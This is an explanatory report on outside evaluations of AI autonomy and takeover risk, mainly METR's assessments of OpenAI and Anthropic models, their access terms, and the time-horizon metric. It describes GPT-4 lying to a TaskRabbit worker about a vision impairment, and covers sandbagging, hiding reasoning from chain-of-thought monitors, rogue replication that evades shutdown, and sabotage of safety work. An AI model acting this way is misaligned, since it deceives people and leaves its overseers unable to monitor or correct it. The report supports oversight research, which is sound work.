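# External evaluations of AI autonomy and loss of control, and how they differ from compliance audits

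## What external evaluations and compliance audits are

Companies that build the most advanced AI systems test those systems themselves, and some also allow outsiders to conduct external evaluations or compliance audits. An external evaluation is a technical study of an AI system or its developer, carried out by an outside body to answer an open question about risk. A compliance audit is an outside check of whether an organisation meets requirements set in advance, and it ends in a finding of conformity or non-conformity. Auditors call each of these written requirements a criterion and compare evidence with it.

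External evaluations and compliance audits can both cover many risks, from the theft of customer data to assistance with biological weapons. A small group of research organisations concentrates on the risk that AI systems could act on their own in ways their developers cannot stop.

### Agents, autonomy and loss of control

A language model by itself produces only text. A programmer turns it into an AI agent by connecting it to a scaffold, which is software that sends the model a goal and a list of actions, carries out the action the model selects, and returns the result so that the model can select another. The actions might include running code, reading a web page or sending an email. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) uses "agentic" for systems that can accomplish goals nobody has spelled out in detail and can plan over the long term. The report adds that the word is not meant to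 suggest sentience.

Autonomy is the extent to which an agent can complete a task without a person stepping in. METR, a nonprofit that has done much of the published work in this area, describes a range from suggesting small code edits to doing AI research with no human help.

The companies at issue are frontier developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best in existence across a wide range of capability benchmarks. A frontier developer is a company that trains such models from scratch or significantly extends their capabilities through further training or new tools. A company that only builds a product on someone else's model does not qualify. The threshold rises as the best models improve, so a developer has to keep improving its own models to remain in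 the category.

Loss of control occurs when AI systems act outside anyone's effective control and control is hard to regain. Brundage and colleagues distinguish a passive form, in which people can no longer monitor or correct what a system does, from an active form, in which the system resists their oversight. An agent that deletes the wrong files but stops when an engineer ends the process has caused an accident, but this is not loss of control in this sense because the engineer could easily stop it.

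Smaller events can still be warnings. In October 2026, three US agencies issued voluntary guidance on incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' rules or safeguards, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Among other things, the agencies ask developers to confirm that they have contained an agent before it resumes work. Such an incident becomes loss of control only if containment fails and keeps failing.

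### One company, two questions

Suppose a developer has promised in a published safety policy to test, before releasing any new model, whether the model can copy itself to another computer and keep running there.

A compliance auditor checks whether a company runs the tests its policy promises. That promise is the audit's criterion. The auditor asks for a list of the models the company released during the year, then for each model's test records, with dates and the name of whoever signed off. She may also interview the staff who ran the tests. If the company released four models and can produce records for only three, she reports a non-conformity. She needs to be good at finding out whether records are complete and genuine, and she can do a fair amount of this without a view on how dangerous the models are.

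An external evaluator would ask whether a model could keep itself running against its developer's will. Nobody has written down what would count as a "yes", so the evaluator has to work out which abilities the model would need (getting money, renting a server, staying hidden), build tasks that exercise them, connect the model to a scaffold, observe what it does, and argue for an answer based on the results. That answer will be something like "probably not, for this version, with these tools", and another competent team might disagree.

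An evaluation and an audit can reach different conclusions. The company could pass the audit with complete records of a self-copying test so badly made that no model could succeed at it, and those records would be no evidence about the danger. It could also fail the audit over missing paperwork for a model that could not copy itself. When a company announces that outsiders have "independently assessed" its model, readers first need to know whether the outsiders tested the model's abilities or checked the company's compliance.

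### Evaluation, verification and audit

The terminology does not help much with this. The most careful recent attempt to clarify it is a paper by Brundage and colleagues. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research (another research evaluator) and UL Solutions (a product-testing and certification company), though the paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim.

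They define verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as a company's stated figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI models or systems, or of the organisations that operate them. They use "assessment" for work that involves verification, evaluation or both. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to assure others that the organisation's statements are accurate, that it meets the standards that apply to it, or both.

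In the earlier example of the developer with the self-copying test, checking that the company ran the test on the date it gives is verification, while measuring how far the model gets in copying itself is evaluation. Either could form part of an audit.

These definitions do not exactly match the two kinds of work. "Evaluation" includes tests that a developer runs on its own models, which are not external, and "audit" covers more than compliance audits. The auditors Brundage and colleagues propose would check a company against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice, but they would also choose their own metrics, attack the safeguards, and follow up problems that nobody had listed beforehand. Brundage and colleagues warn against letting the audit become "a checkbox exercise". They propose a compliance audit and much of an external evaluation in one engagement.

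In everyday use the word is looser still, and people often call all three activities audits. The same paper states that frontier AI auditing, as it defines the term, does not yet exist. But it also counts METR's review of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the first audits at the lowest of its AI Assurance Levels, a proposed scale of how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. METR titled that work a review, and by the definitions above it was an external evaluation, because METR was weighing Anthropic's argument about risk. A reader who takes "audit" in the accountant's sense would look for criteria and a pass or fail, and would misread the result.

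A workable test is to class an assessment as a compliance audit, whatever its title, if the criteria were written down before the assessors started and the finding is whether the organisation met them.

### Who does the work

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research, pronounced "meter") says its purpose is to find out whether the developers of the most advanced agents "are on track to lose control of them". It says it is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office, and has accepted no funding from AI companies. It does accept significant free use of their models, and it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its founder, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, described part of its role as independently assessing developers' arguments that their models are safe. She noted that this means competing with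 those developers for staff.

An evaluator that refuses a developer's money still depends on the developer, because it needs the developer's consent to see anything that is not public. METR's list of its assessments up to September 2026 includes fifteen evaluations of particular models. METR did twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three, which it did with no company involvement, were all of Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

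Apollo Research, in London, specialises in studying whether models deceive the people who oversee them. Redwood Research, in California, works on how a developer could keep control of a model even if the model were working against it. The groups overlap and lend each other staff. METR reported in October 2026 that one of its employees and one of Redwood's had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

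Governments also do this work. The UK AI Security Institute tests models before release, as does a centre at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Brundage and colleagues credit the two with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. In May 2026 the US centre gained agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment, which it announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The centre was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. But Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press story of November 2026,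 reported that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems operate, so outsiders currently have little way of knowing what it learns from its new access.

Compliance auditors come from older professions. They include audit firms like those that examine company accounts, certification bodies that attest that a product or an organisation meets a published standard, and verifiers licensed by a public authority. Some of their AI work is voluntary, and some is done under laws that now require an outside audit. The organisation being examined usually pays. Brundage and colleagues point out that this can work, as when companies pay Underwriters Laboratories to certify consumer products because buyers avoid products without a trusted mark. They also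 cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

### From single models to whole companies

Research evaluations of AI autonomy go back to ARC Evals, a small team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). OpenAI gave the team early access to several versions of GPT-4. METR dates the resulting assessment, which also covered Anthropic's Claude, to 17 March 2023.

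ARC wanted to know whether GPT-4 could replicate itself and acquire resources without help. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, the team put the model into a simple loop that let it run code, reason in text before acting, and delegate work to copies of itself. They then tested whether this program, running on a cloud service with a little money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies of itself, and make itself harder to get rid of. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on its current server.

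In one task that became famous, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site where people hire others for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was talking to a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and he gave it the answer. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) treats this as proof that GPT-4 was already competent at social manipulation, but also notes that ARC's fuller account shows heavy human scaffolding, meaning that people gave the model a lot of help. I think that help considerably weakens the claim about GPT-4's competence.

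In what OpenAI called preliminary experiments, ARC found the versions it tested ineffective at replicating autonomously. ARC could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further for the tasks. It also did not test the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was in some cases better at solving problems. Limits in these two areas were among the weaknesses that had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* that ARC would need to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could reliably judge the released model.

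The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and on 4 December 2023 it became a separate nonprofit called METR. For nearly two years after that, it kept to the pattern of its first assessment and tested what developers' new models could do. Every entry on METR's list before October 2025 concerns particular models, but only three of the ten entries from then until September 2026 do. The other seven deal with a developer's own testing methods or risk reports, its internal monitoring, a hacking incident, or how several companies use AI.

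The reason for the change is that danger can begin before a model is released to the public. Brundage and colleagues observe that a developer may use a system internally that it never releases, and a model can cause harm inside the company. A test just before public launch would come too late to prevent that harm, and would never happen if the model weren't released.

The largest assessment of the newer kind so far is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR looked at the risk of a rogue deployment, a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against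 efforts to shut it down. METR wrote in its *Progress Report* (2026) that, for risks from misaligned AI, periodic assessments of a company are much more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. It still evaluates individual models before release, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September.

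## Agreeing the question, the access and the terms of publication

Before testing an unreleased model, an evaluator has to agree with the developer on what it is trying to find out, what it will be able to see, and what it may publish. A poor agreement on any of these can spoil good tests. METR's November 2025 report on its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, shows how this works in practice. It includes METR's timetable, the statements METR took on trust from OpenAI, and the terms METR worked under.

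### Turning a threat model into a question

Much of this work is concerned with an AI takeover, in which AI systems disempower the world's governments and perhaps kill a great many people. Nobody can test for a takeover directly, so an evaluator starts from a threat model, a description of a path from an AI system's abilities and behaviour to a specific serious harm. The evaluator then looks for a step on that path that the system could not easily skip and that a test could detect.

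For Codex-Max, METR chose two such steps, which it calls precursors. One is AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold compared with working without AI, or that otherwise sets off a rapid "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. The other is rogue replication, the ability of AI systems to acquire and keep the resources they need to run independently of humans, and to evade shutdown.

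Both are still too vague to test. METR's reasoning about the tenfold speed-up shows how to make them more precise. Reading, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes a programmer more than a tenth of the time it would take to write it, at least in some areas. If checking takes 15% of the original time, the work can go at most about 6.7 times faster, however quickly the model writes. A tenfold speed-up would therefore need agents that do nearly all the engineering with very little checking, and the question becomes whether agents are reliable enough on long tasks to work that way. Rogue replication leads to a similar question, because an agent hiding from police and fraud investigators would have to carry out complicated operations with few mistakes.

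METR could therefore assess both precursors mainly through one measurement, the model's time horizon. This is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. But a flaw in this measurement affects both answers.

The question also needs to specify the period it covers. Either precursor could do harm before a model's public release, so METR asked what OpenAI might build over the next six months as well as what Codex-Max could already do. In its evaluation of GPT-5 a few months earlier, METR had asked whether "incremental development" would be dangerous, meaning a capability gain no larger than the one between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. METR came to see a risk of circularity, because a surprisingly capable successor would fall outside the definition and so could never prove the assessment wrong. Specifying a number of months avoids most of this problem, although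 METR still excluded exceptional algorithmic breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing power.

An evaluator should also decide which results would count as worrying before it sees any. METR (2024) advised developers to set such thresholds very conservatively in a first round of testing, because a developer whose model crosses one can pause and gather more evidence. But a developer that designs new tests after a bad result may come under intense pressure to design ones that give the result it wants.

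It can also be unclear what kind of claim a test supports, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state this in their reports. To claim that a score is close to the most a model can do, an evaluator should give the model the best tools and budget a capable user would reasonably have. To compare two models, it should keep the setup fixed. OpenAI gives METR's time-horizon test as an example of a fixed setup for comparison, but METR also used the test on Codex-Max to help put an upper limit on risk. METR tried to make up for the fixed setup with extra checks, including trials of other scaffolds.

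### What ruling out the precursors leaves open

The argument for low risk is that if every likely route to takeover requires at least one of these two abilities, a model that lacks both cannot complete any of them, whatever its goals. An evaluator can then judge the danger without knowing how the model would choose to behave, which is harder to test. METR did not assess Codex-Max's alignment, meaning whether its goals and behaviour match what its developer intends.

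The weak point is the assumption that all the routes require these abilities. METR acknowledged that some may not, and gave sabotage inside an AI developer as its main example. A model that writes code and runs experiments there could plant faults in safety research or security systems. It wouldn't need to rent a server or earn money, because the company would already have given it access. METR warned that undetected sabotage could make a takeover harder to prevent later.

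METR had assessed this risk for GPT-5 and in a review of an Anthropic report, but dropped it for Codex-Max. Deciding which kinds of sabotage to cover had become increasingly hard, and METR thought that a convincing assessment might need much deeper work with the developer. It kept only parts of the question, such as whether the model might have tampered with the evidence. It also left out misuse by people, biological and other mass-casualty weapons, and persuasion.

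These are large omissions. METR concluded that takeover risk from OpenAI's agents over the following six months was "very low" if trends held, and immediately repeated the caveat about sabotage. The finding covers only two routes to takeover, but quoting it without the caveat makes it appear to cover all of them.

### What the evaluator gets to see

A question is worth asking only if the evaluator has enough access to answer it. The table compares what METR reported receiving from OpenAI for Codex-Max and, seven months later, for GPT-5.6 Sol. An API lets a program send text to a model and receive its replies. A checkpoint is a version of the model saved during training.

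| Kind of access | What it makes possible | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API | Measuring performance on the evaluator's own tasks | An early checkpoint, then the final one | The final checkpoint |
| Raw chain of thought | Looking for signs that the model noticed the test, held back or planned to cheat | Yes | Yes |
| Version without safeguards | Measuring abilities that refusals would hide | None reported | A "railfree" version |
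| Internal documents and written answers | Checking assumptions about training and internal use | Answers to a checklist, benchmark scores, some confidential information | Updated questionnaire answers, benchmark scores, a setup guide, accounts of internal incidents |
| Staff interviews | Following up answers that are vague or incomplete | None reported | None reported |

Chain of thought is the text a model writes as it reasons, before it acts or answers. Developers often hide the raw version from customers, but OpenAI says METR and Apollo Research have had access to it when evaluating OpenAI's models since GPT-5.

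Safeguards matter because a model that refuses a hacking task scores zero whether or not it could have done it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company gives some testers "helpful-only" models, which it trains to answer any request, even a harmful one. Groups testing cybersecurity and biology tried models both with and without safeguards. By default, OpenAI gives outsiders only what it intends to make public or considers ready for customers, and it grants deeper access when an evaluation needs it.

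METR's work with Anthropic offers better examples of access to documents and staff. METR (2025) received both redacted and unredacted drafts of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and verbally, and both the report and METR's review went through several revisions as a result. METR (2026) again had an unredacted version when it reviewed the equivalent report for Claude Opus 4.6. Evaluators need the unredacted version to tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a weakness in the argument.

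Some experiments are too expensive for outsiders to run. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained it further to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. OpenAI judged that few outside organizations had the infrastructure to repeat this, so it asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results over several weeks. It changed the final training process in response and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. This kind of review can catch bad reasoning, but the reviewers still depend on the developer's data.

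The developer can also learn what is in the evaluator's tests. OpenAI gave METR the chain of thought for Codex-Max without zero data retention, an arrangement under which a developer keeps no record of what a tester sends. A developer that keeps test questions could train later models on them, even by accident, which would ruin the test. Google DeepMind has tried a stricter solution in a pilot with AVERI, an auditing organisation led by Miles Brundage. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Google could not see AVERI's test prompts in that pilot. Google DeepMind staff expected this protection to matter most in cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies.

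For GPT-5.6 Sol, the main additions were the "railfree" version (presumably one without the usual guardrails), guidance on setting up OpenAI's own scaffold, and the incidents. The incidents let METR consider whether OpenAI noticed when its models misbehaved inside the company, which METR's own tasks could not show. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared fairly overt misconduct, but worried that further training might only teach models to evade the monitoring. It wrote that nobody can check this in a traditional evaluation before release, because the check needs deep access to the developer's internal systems.

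### Two weeks in November

METR had two weeks for its evaluation of Codex-Max, and published this timetable:

- **4 November:** METR gained access to an early checkpoint.
- **5 November:** METR gained access to the early checkpoint's chain of thought, and sent OpenAI a checklist of questions about the model and the company.
- **7 November:** METR gained access to another checkpoint, also with chain of thought.
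- **10 November:** OpenAI answered the most critical parts of the checklist.
- **11 November:** METR learned that the checkpoint of 7 November was the final one.
- **12 November:** METR learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and the test results, and that it should ideally run the evaluations again.
- **14 November:** METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report for review.

The report is dated 19 November. METR had two days between the warning about the bug and the deadline for a draft. It collected new results, and all the report's figures date from after the warning except where the report clearly refers to an early checkpoint.

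Some supporting checks still used older versions of the model. To find out whether faulty tasks were making the model look weaker than it was, METR's staff read failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint. They also read the chain of thought from 31 attempts at AI research tasks, 11 of them by an early checkpoint. METR called its overall sample of reasoning very limited and said it drew no confident conclusions from it. Even so, the arrangement was better than in 2023, when METR's predecessor never tested the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released.

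An evaluator negotiating similar terms could ask the developer to name the final version by an agreed date, and to move the deadline if a fault forces new tests. Without such a clause, the evaluator has to do fewer checks whenever the developer causes a delay.

### Statements taken on trust

The checklist of 5 November included a request for what METR calls developer assurances, which are statements by a developer that an evaluator relies on without verifying. METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers and wrote that it had assumed they were true for the assessment.

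Some of OpenAI's answers concerned whether the tests could mislead. It stated that the model's relevant capabilities had not been artificially suppressed, and that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought. METR needed the second assurance because it was checking for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, partly by reading the chain of thought. If OpenAI had trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent, an innocent-looking transcript would be weak evidence. OpenAI also stated that the measured capabilities fitted the trend it expected from the scale of training, and that it had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

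Other answers concerned OpenAI's own use of the model. The company stated that it did not rely on Codex-Max for critical safety or evaluation work, and that it did not let the model handle security-critical functions without some human oversight. METR relied on these statements to assess whether the model had unexpectedly easy opportunities for sabotage.

The last item is even harder for a reader to judge. METR's forecast allowed for the possibility that OpenAI was using models as good as Codex-Max internally some time before release. METR had heard nothing from OpenAI about this gap when it settled on 60 days. OpenAI then shared confidential information about the assumptions behind the forecast, and METR wrote that this made it more confident in its upper limit. Readers cannot see that information, so they have to trust METR's judgement of it and OpenAI's honesty in supplying it.

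The assurances are limited by their wording. OpenAI said it had no *known* evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results, and no *particular reason* to think GPT-5's chain of thought was harder to monitor than METR would assume. A company that had never looked into either matter could honestly say the same. The assurance about training rules out only *direct* pressure on the model to hide its reasoning. An evaluator using such a checklist could learn more by also asking what the developer did to find out, who did it, and whether the developer kept records. The assurances are still useful because METR published what its conclusion depended on, so anyone who later learns that one of them was false can see which part of the argument fails.

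### Who may publish what

METR did this work under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's report. METR thinks developers should be able to share technical details in confidence and check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal them. Without such protection, a developer would have little reason to show an outsider its models' chain of thought or describe their training.

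But the contracts cover more than trade secrets. OpenAI has published illustrative excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One lets the tester use its work for non-commercial research and academic publication, but only after OpenAI has approved the text in writing. Confidential information includes any model not yet available to the public, that model's outputs, anything the tester produced by using it, and the terms of the agreement. Another excerpt exempts results from a publicly released version from confidentiality, and the duty to keep other information confidential ends after two years unless it is a trade secret.

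Under terms like these, the evaluator's freedom to speak depends heavily on whether the developer releases the model. If an evaluator finds a model so dangerous that the developer shelves it, the evaluator needs permission to tell anyone why, so the public would hear least about the models with the worst results.

METR described a similar division, though its contract may differ in detail. It could freely publish the parts of its evaluation that depended only on access that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

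OpenAI does not seem to have used this right to change the findings. METR wrote that the review had not led it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone. It also wrote that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was about confidentiality and intellectual property. OpenAI describes its reviews more broadly, as checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy. That difference could matter in a dispute, because a developer that dislikes a finding can often call it inaccurate.

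These terms improve on the earliest ones. METR wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that it had neither the right nor the responsibility to disclose findings from its first work on GPT-4 and Claude to anyone outside the companies. Nobody had formally expected the findings to influence release decisions. Since November 2025, however, the terms have hardly changed. METR attached almost the same note on independence to its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the wider access did not bring a stronger right to publish.

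### Money and free tokens

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors and says that payment never depends on the results. Some assessors, including METR, decline payment. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR's *Why donate?* says that METR cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. This is stricter than the policy described in an undated post by elizabethbarnes, which said METR was open to donations from individual employees, excluding senior decision-makers, if such donations made up less than half its funding.

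METR refuses fees from the companies it evaluates, which would be the most obvious source of bias, but it accepts free use of their models, which is a smaller one. Developers charge for their models by the token, a unit of text roughly the length of a short word. OpenAI counts free token credits as compensation, whereas METR treats them as access. elizabethbarnes listed them among METR's conflicting incentives, and noted that several companies also give METR free use for research unconnected with any evaluation. A developer in a dispute with METR could therefore make that research more expensive by withdrawing the free use.

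### Protecting what the evaluator learns

An evaluator that wants access to a developer's confidential information has to show that it can protect it. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each non-public model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when both people in a conversation know which model it is. Only people working on an evaluation can see the model's output. New staff practise answering awkward questions, and METR warns them about slips such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room display.

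Under the same policy, METR asks its staff not to comment on AI developers using non-public information. Except in official communication, it also asks them to avoid remarks such as "No lab currently has anything close to being able to do this task". The rule makes sense, because such a remark would reveal what METR had or had not seen. But it also means that some of the best-informed people outside the companies have to keep quiet in public debate about them.

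These precautions have not always been enough. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server, through an app written largely by AI. A flaw in the app silently disabled the login check. An attacker found the server and asked one of the agents for its API key, the secret code that gave access to models on METR's account. Over three weeks the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use enormous numbers of tokens, and because the tokens were free, so there was no natural spending limit.

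In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into giving up their passwords. At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a route into a database of unpublished results, which by mistake included some data from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the fault. The attackers had probed the same route in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the fault or reached any non-public data.

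METR believes the attackers accessed no sensitive information in either incident, although the database fault had made some accessible. It called both incidents near-misses and has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. Before the first attack, METR had obtained a SOC 2 Type I certification, which comes from an outside check of an organisation's security controls, but a researcher still put a key on a personal server.

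Deeper access makes an evaluator a more attractive target, since a key to a model without safeguards would be worth much more to a criminal than a key to a public one. A careless evaluator can also endanger other people. OpenAI reported that Irregular, a company that tests its models' hacking abilities, had meant to run some tests without internet access, but that a configuration error let the models reach the internet. In August 2026 METR said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. A developer may therefore have good security reasons to refuse access, but it can also use security as an excuse, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which.

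### Dependence on goodwill

The most serious objection to these arrangements is that the developer controls almost all of them. The developer decides whether an evaluation happens, which version the evaluator tests and for how long, and which of the evaluator's questions to answer. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test the next model has a reason to avoid offending the developer, even if nobody mentions it.

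METR's record shows how much external evaluation depends on which developers are willing to take part. All twelve model evaluations that METR lists as partnerships were of models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Google and Meta have taken part in METR's wider work on company risk, but none of their models appears on that list. Once a model is public, METR can also test it without the developer's help, as it did with the DeepSeek and Qwen models, but it then gets no assurances from the company and no view of what happens inside it.

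METR accepts much of this, but argues in its reports on Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol that informal arrangements let evaluators and developers try out methods without the added friction of a formal oversight relationship. This argument has some merit. The developer assurances checklist came out of one such trial, and legal rules written in 2023 would probably have focused on tests just before public release, which METR now considers much less promising than assessments of whole companies.

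The reply is better as a defence of METR's research than as a reason for the public to rely on the results. A developer that shares embarrassing incidents, as OpenAI did, gives METR material for an unflattering report. Developers with worse incidents can keep them to themselves or decline to take part. METR has said for years that third-party evaluators should have formal arrangements and guaranteed access. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, it wrote that its decision on expanding this work would depend partly on whether governments made such access compulsory.

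## Measuring what a model can do on its own

METR's finding of low risk for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max depended mainly on the model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure to put very weak and very strong models on one scale. Ordinary benchmarks can't do this because the best models soon get nearly everything right, and a score of 60% on one benchmark can't be compared with 40% on another.

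A two-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, based on how long they take people, rather than how long the agent can work before it goes wrong. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A thousand one-hour maths problems would not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each.

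To calculate a time horizon, an evaluator collects tasks, times skilled people on them, has the agent attempt them, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted success rate is 50%. Choices at each step can change the result substantially.

### Collecting tasks and timing people

The first version of the suite had 170 tasks from three sets:

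| Task set | Tasks | Time a human needs | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | Choosing which of four files is most likely to contain a password |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Writing a script that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Restoring the performance of a small language model after someone has scrambled part of it |

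Most HCAST tasks concern software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and RE-Bench consists of AI research problems. Kwa and colleagues wrote the SWAA tasks because the other two sets were too hard for older models, and GPT-3 failed every task in both sets. A program scores every task, and METR keeps most tasks private so that developers do not accidentally train models on them.

The human times come from more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks. For the other tasks, METR hired contractors with an average of about five years' experience, recorded their screens, and paid bonuses for success and speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less affected by one very slow attempt than an ordinary average. For 21 HCAST tasks, researchers estimated the time instead. Every RE-Bench task counts as eight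 hours, because METR gave people eight hours and asked them to do as well as they could.

Counting only successful attempts biases estimates of how long tasks take. On long tasks, often more than half the contractors failed, and those who finished may have been the quickest. This would make the tasks look shorter than they are and the models look weaker. If METR had graded the contractors as it grades models, their time horizon would have been about an hour and a half, though METR was paying them to spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low because the payment scheme encouraged people to give up early and try another task.

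A second bias, which makes models look stronger, is that the contractors were new to the code they worked on. To measure the effect, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own software. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The models' results fitted the contractors' times much better than the maintainers', so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

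Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the human sample is very small and biased. He has a point, since only 286 of the successful human attempts were at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If all the human times were double what they should be, every model's time horizon would be doubled too, and comparisons between models would still hold. An error that affects only the long tasks is worse, because it distorts only the strongest models' results.

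### Fitting the curve

Kwa and colleagues had each agent attempt each task about eight times, and METR now uses six attempts. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure. Where a task has a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark from human performance, so that an agent passes an RE-Bench task if it does at least as well as the average person did in about eight hours. A statistical program then fits this formula to the results:

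$$p = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot \beta\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the human time for the task. The program chooses the values of *h* and *β* that best match the agent's record. When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. *β* measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two makes the same difference as going from ten minutes to twenty. The program gives less weight to similar tasks, so that a large family of near-identical puzzles cannot dominate the result.

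A model's success rate on an individual task can be far from 50%, even when the task is as long as the model's 50% time horizon. GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when METR examined its results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of these tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The essay *How to game the METR plot* criticises the assumption that success follows this curve. It argues that with few tasks in the relevant range, a new model that solves one more of them is almost guaranteed to continue the upward trend. Kwa and colleagues found the fit fairly good, though success rates jump between the SWAA tasks and the longer ones instead of falling smoothly. The assumption does little harm when a suite has many tasks on both sides of a model's 50% point, but it matters much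 more when the model has solved nearly everything, because the position of that point then depends largely on the curve's shape. Small technical settings such as regularization, which limits how extreme the fitted values can be, can also affect the result. In March 2026 METR corrected a regularization mistake that had affected its published measurements.

### GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as a worked example

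METR put the 50% time horizon of Codex-Max at about 2 hours 40 minutes and its 80% time horizon at about 30 minutes. A reader can calculate the whole curve from these two points and use it to estimate the model's chance of success on a task of any length. METR did not publish the curve's slope or these estimates.

The calculation is easiest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The log-odds are about 1.39 (the logarithm of 4) at 80% and 0 at 50%. Going from 30 to 160 minutes takes about 2.4 doublings, so the log-odds fall by 1.39 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.57, each time the task doubles in length.

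An eight-hour task is three times as long as a 160-minute one, or about 1.6 doublings. The log-odds of success are then about −0.91, or a success rate of about 29%. The same method gives about 16% for a 20-hour task. It also implies that the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 37 seconds. That figure is probably worthless, and METR does not report 99% time horizons. Measuring one would require many very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could ruin the result.

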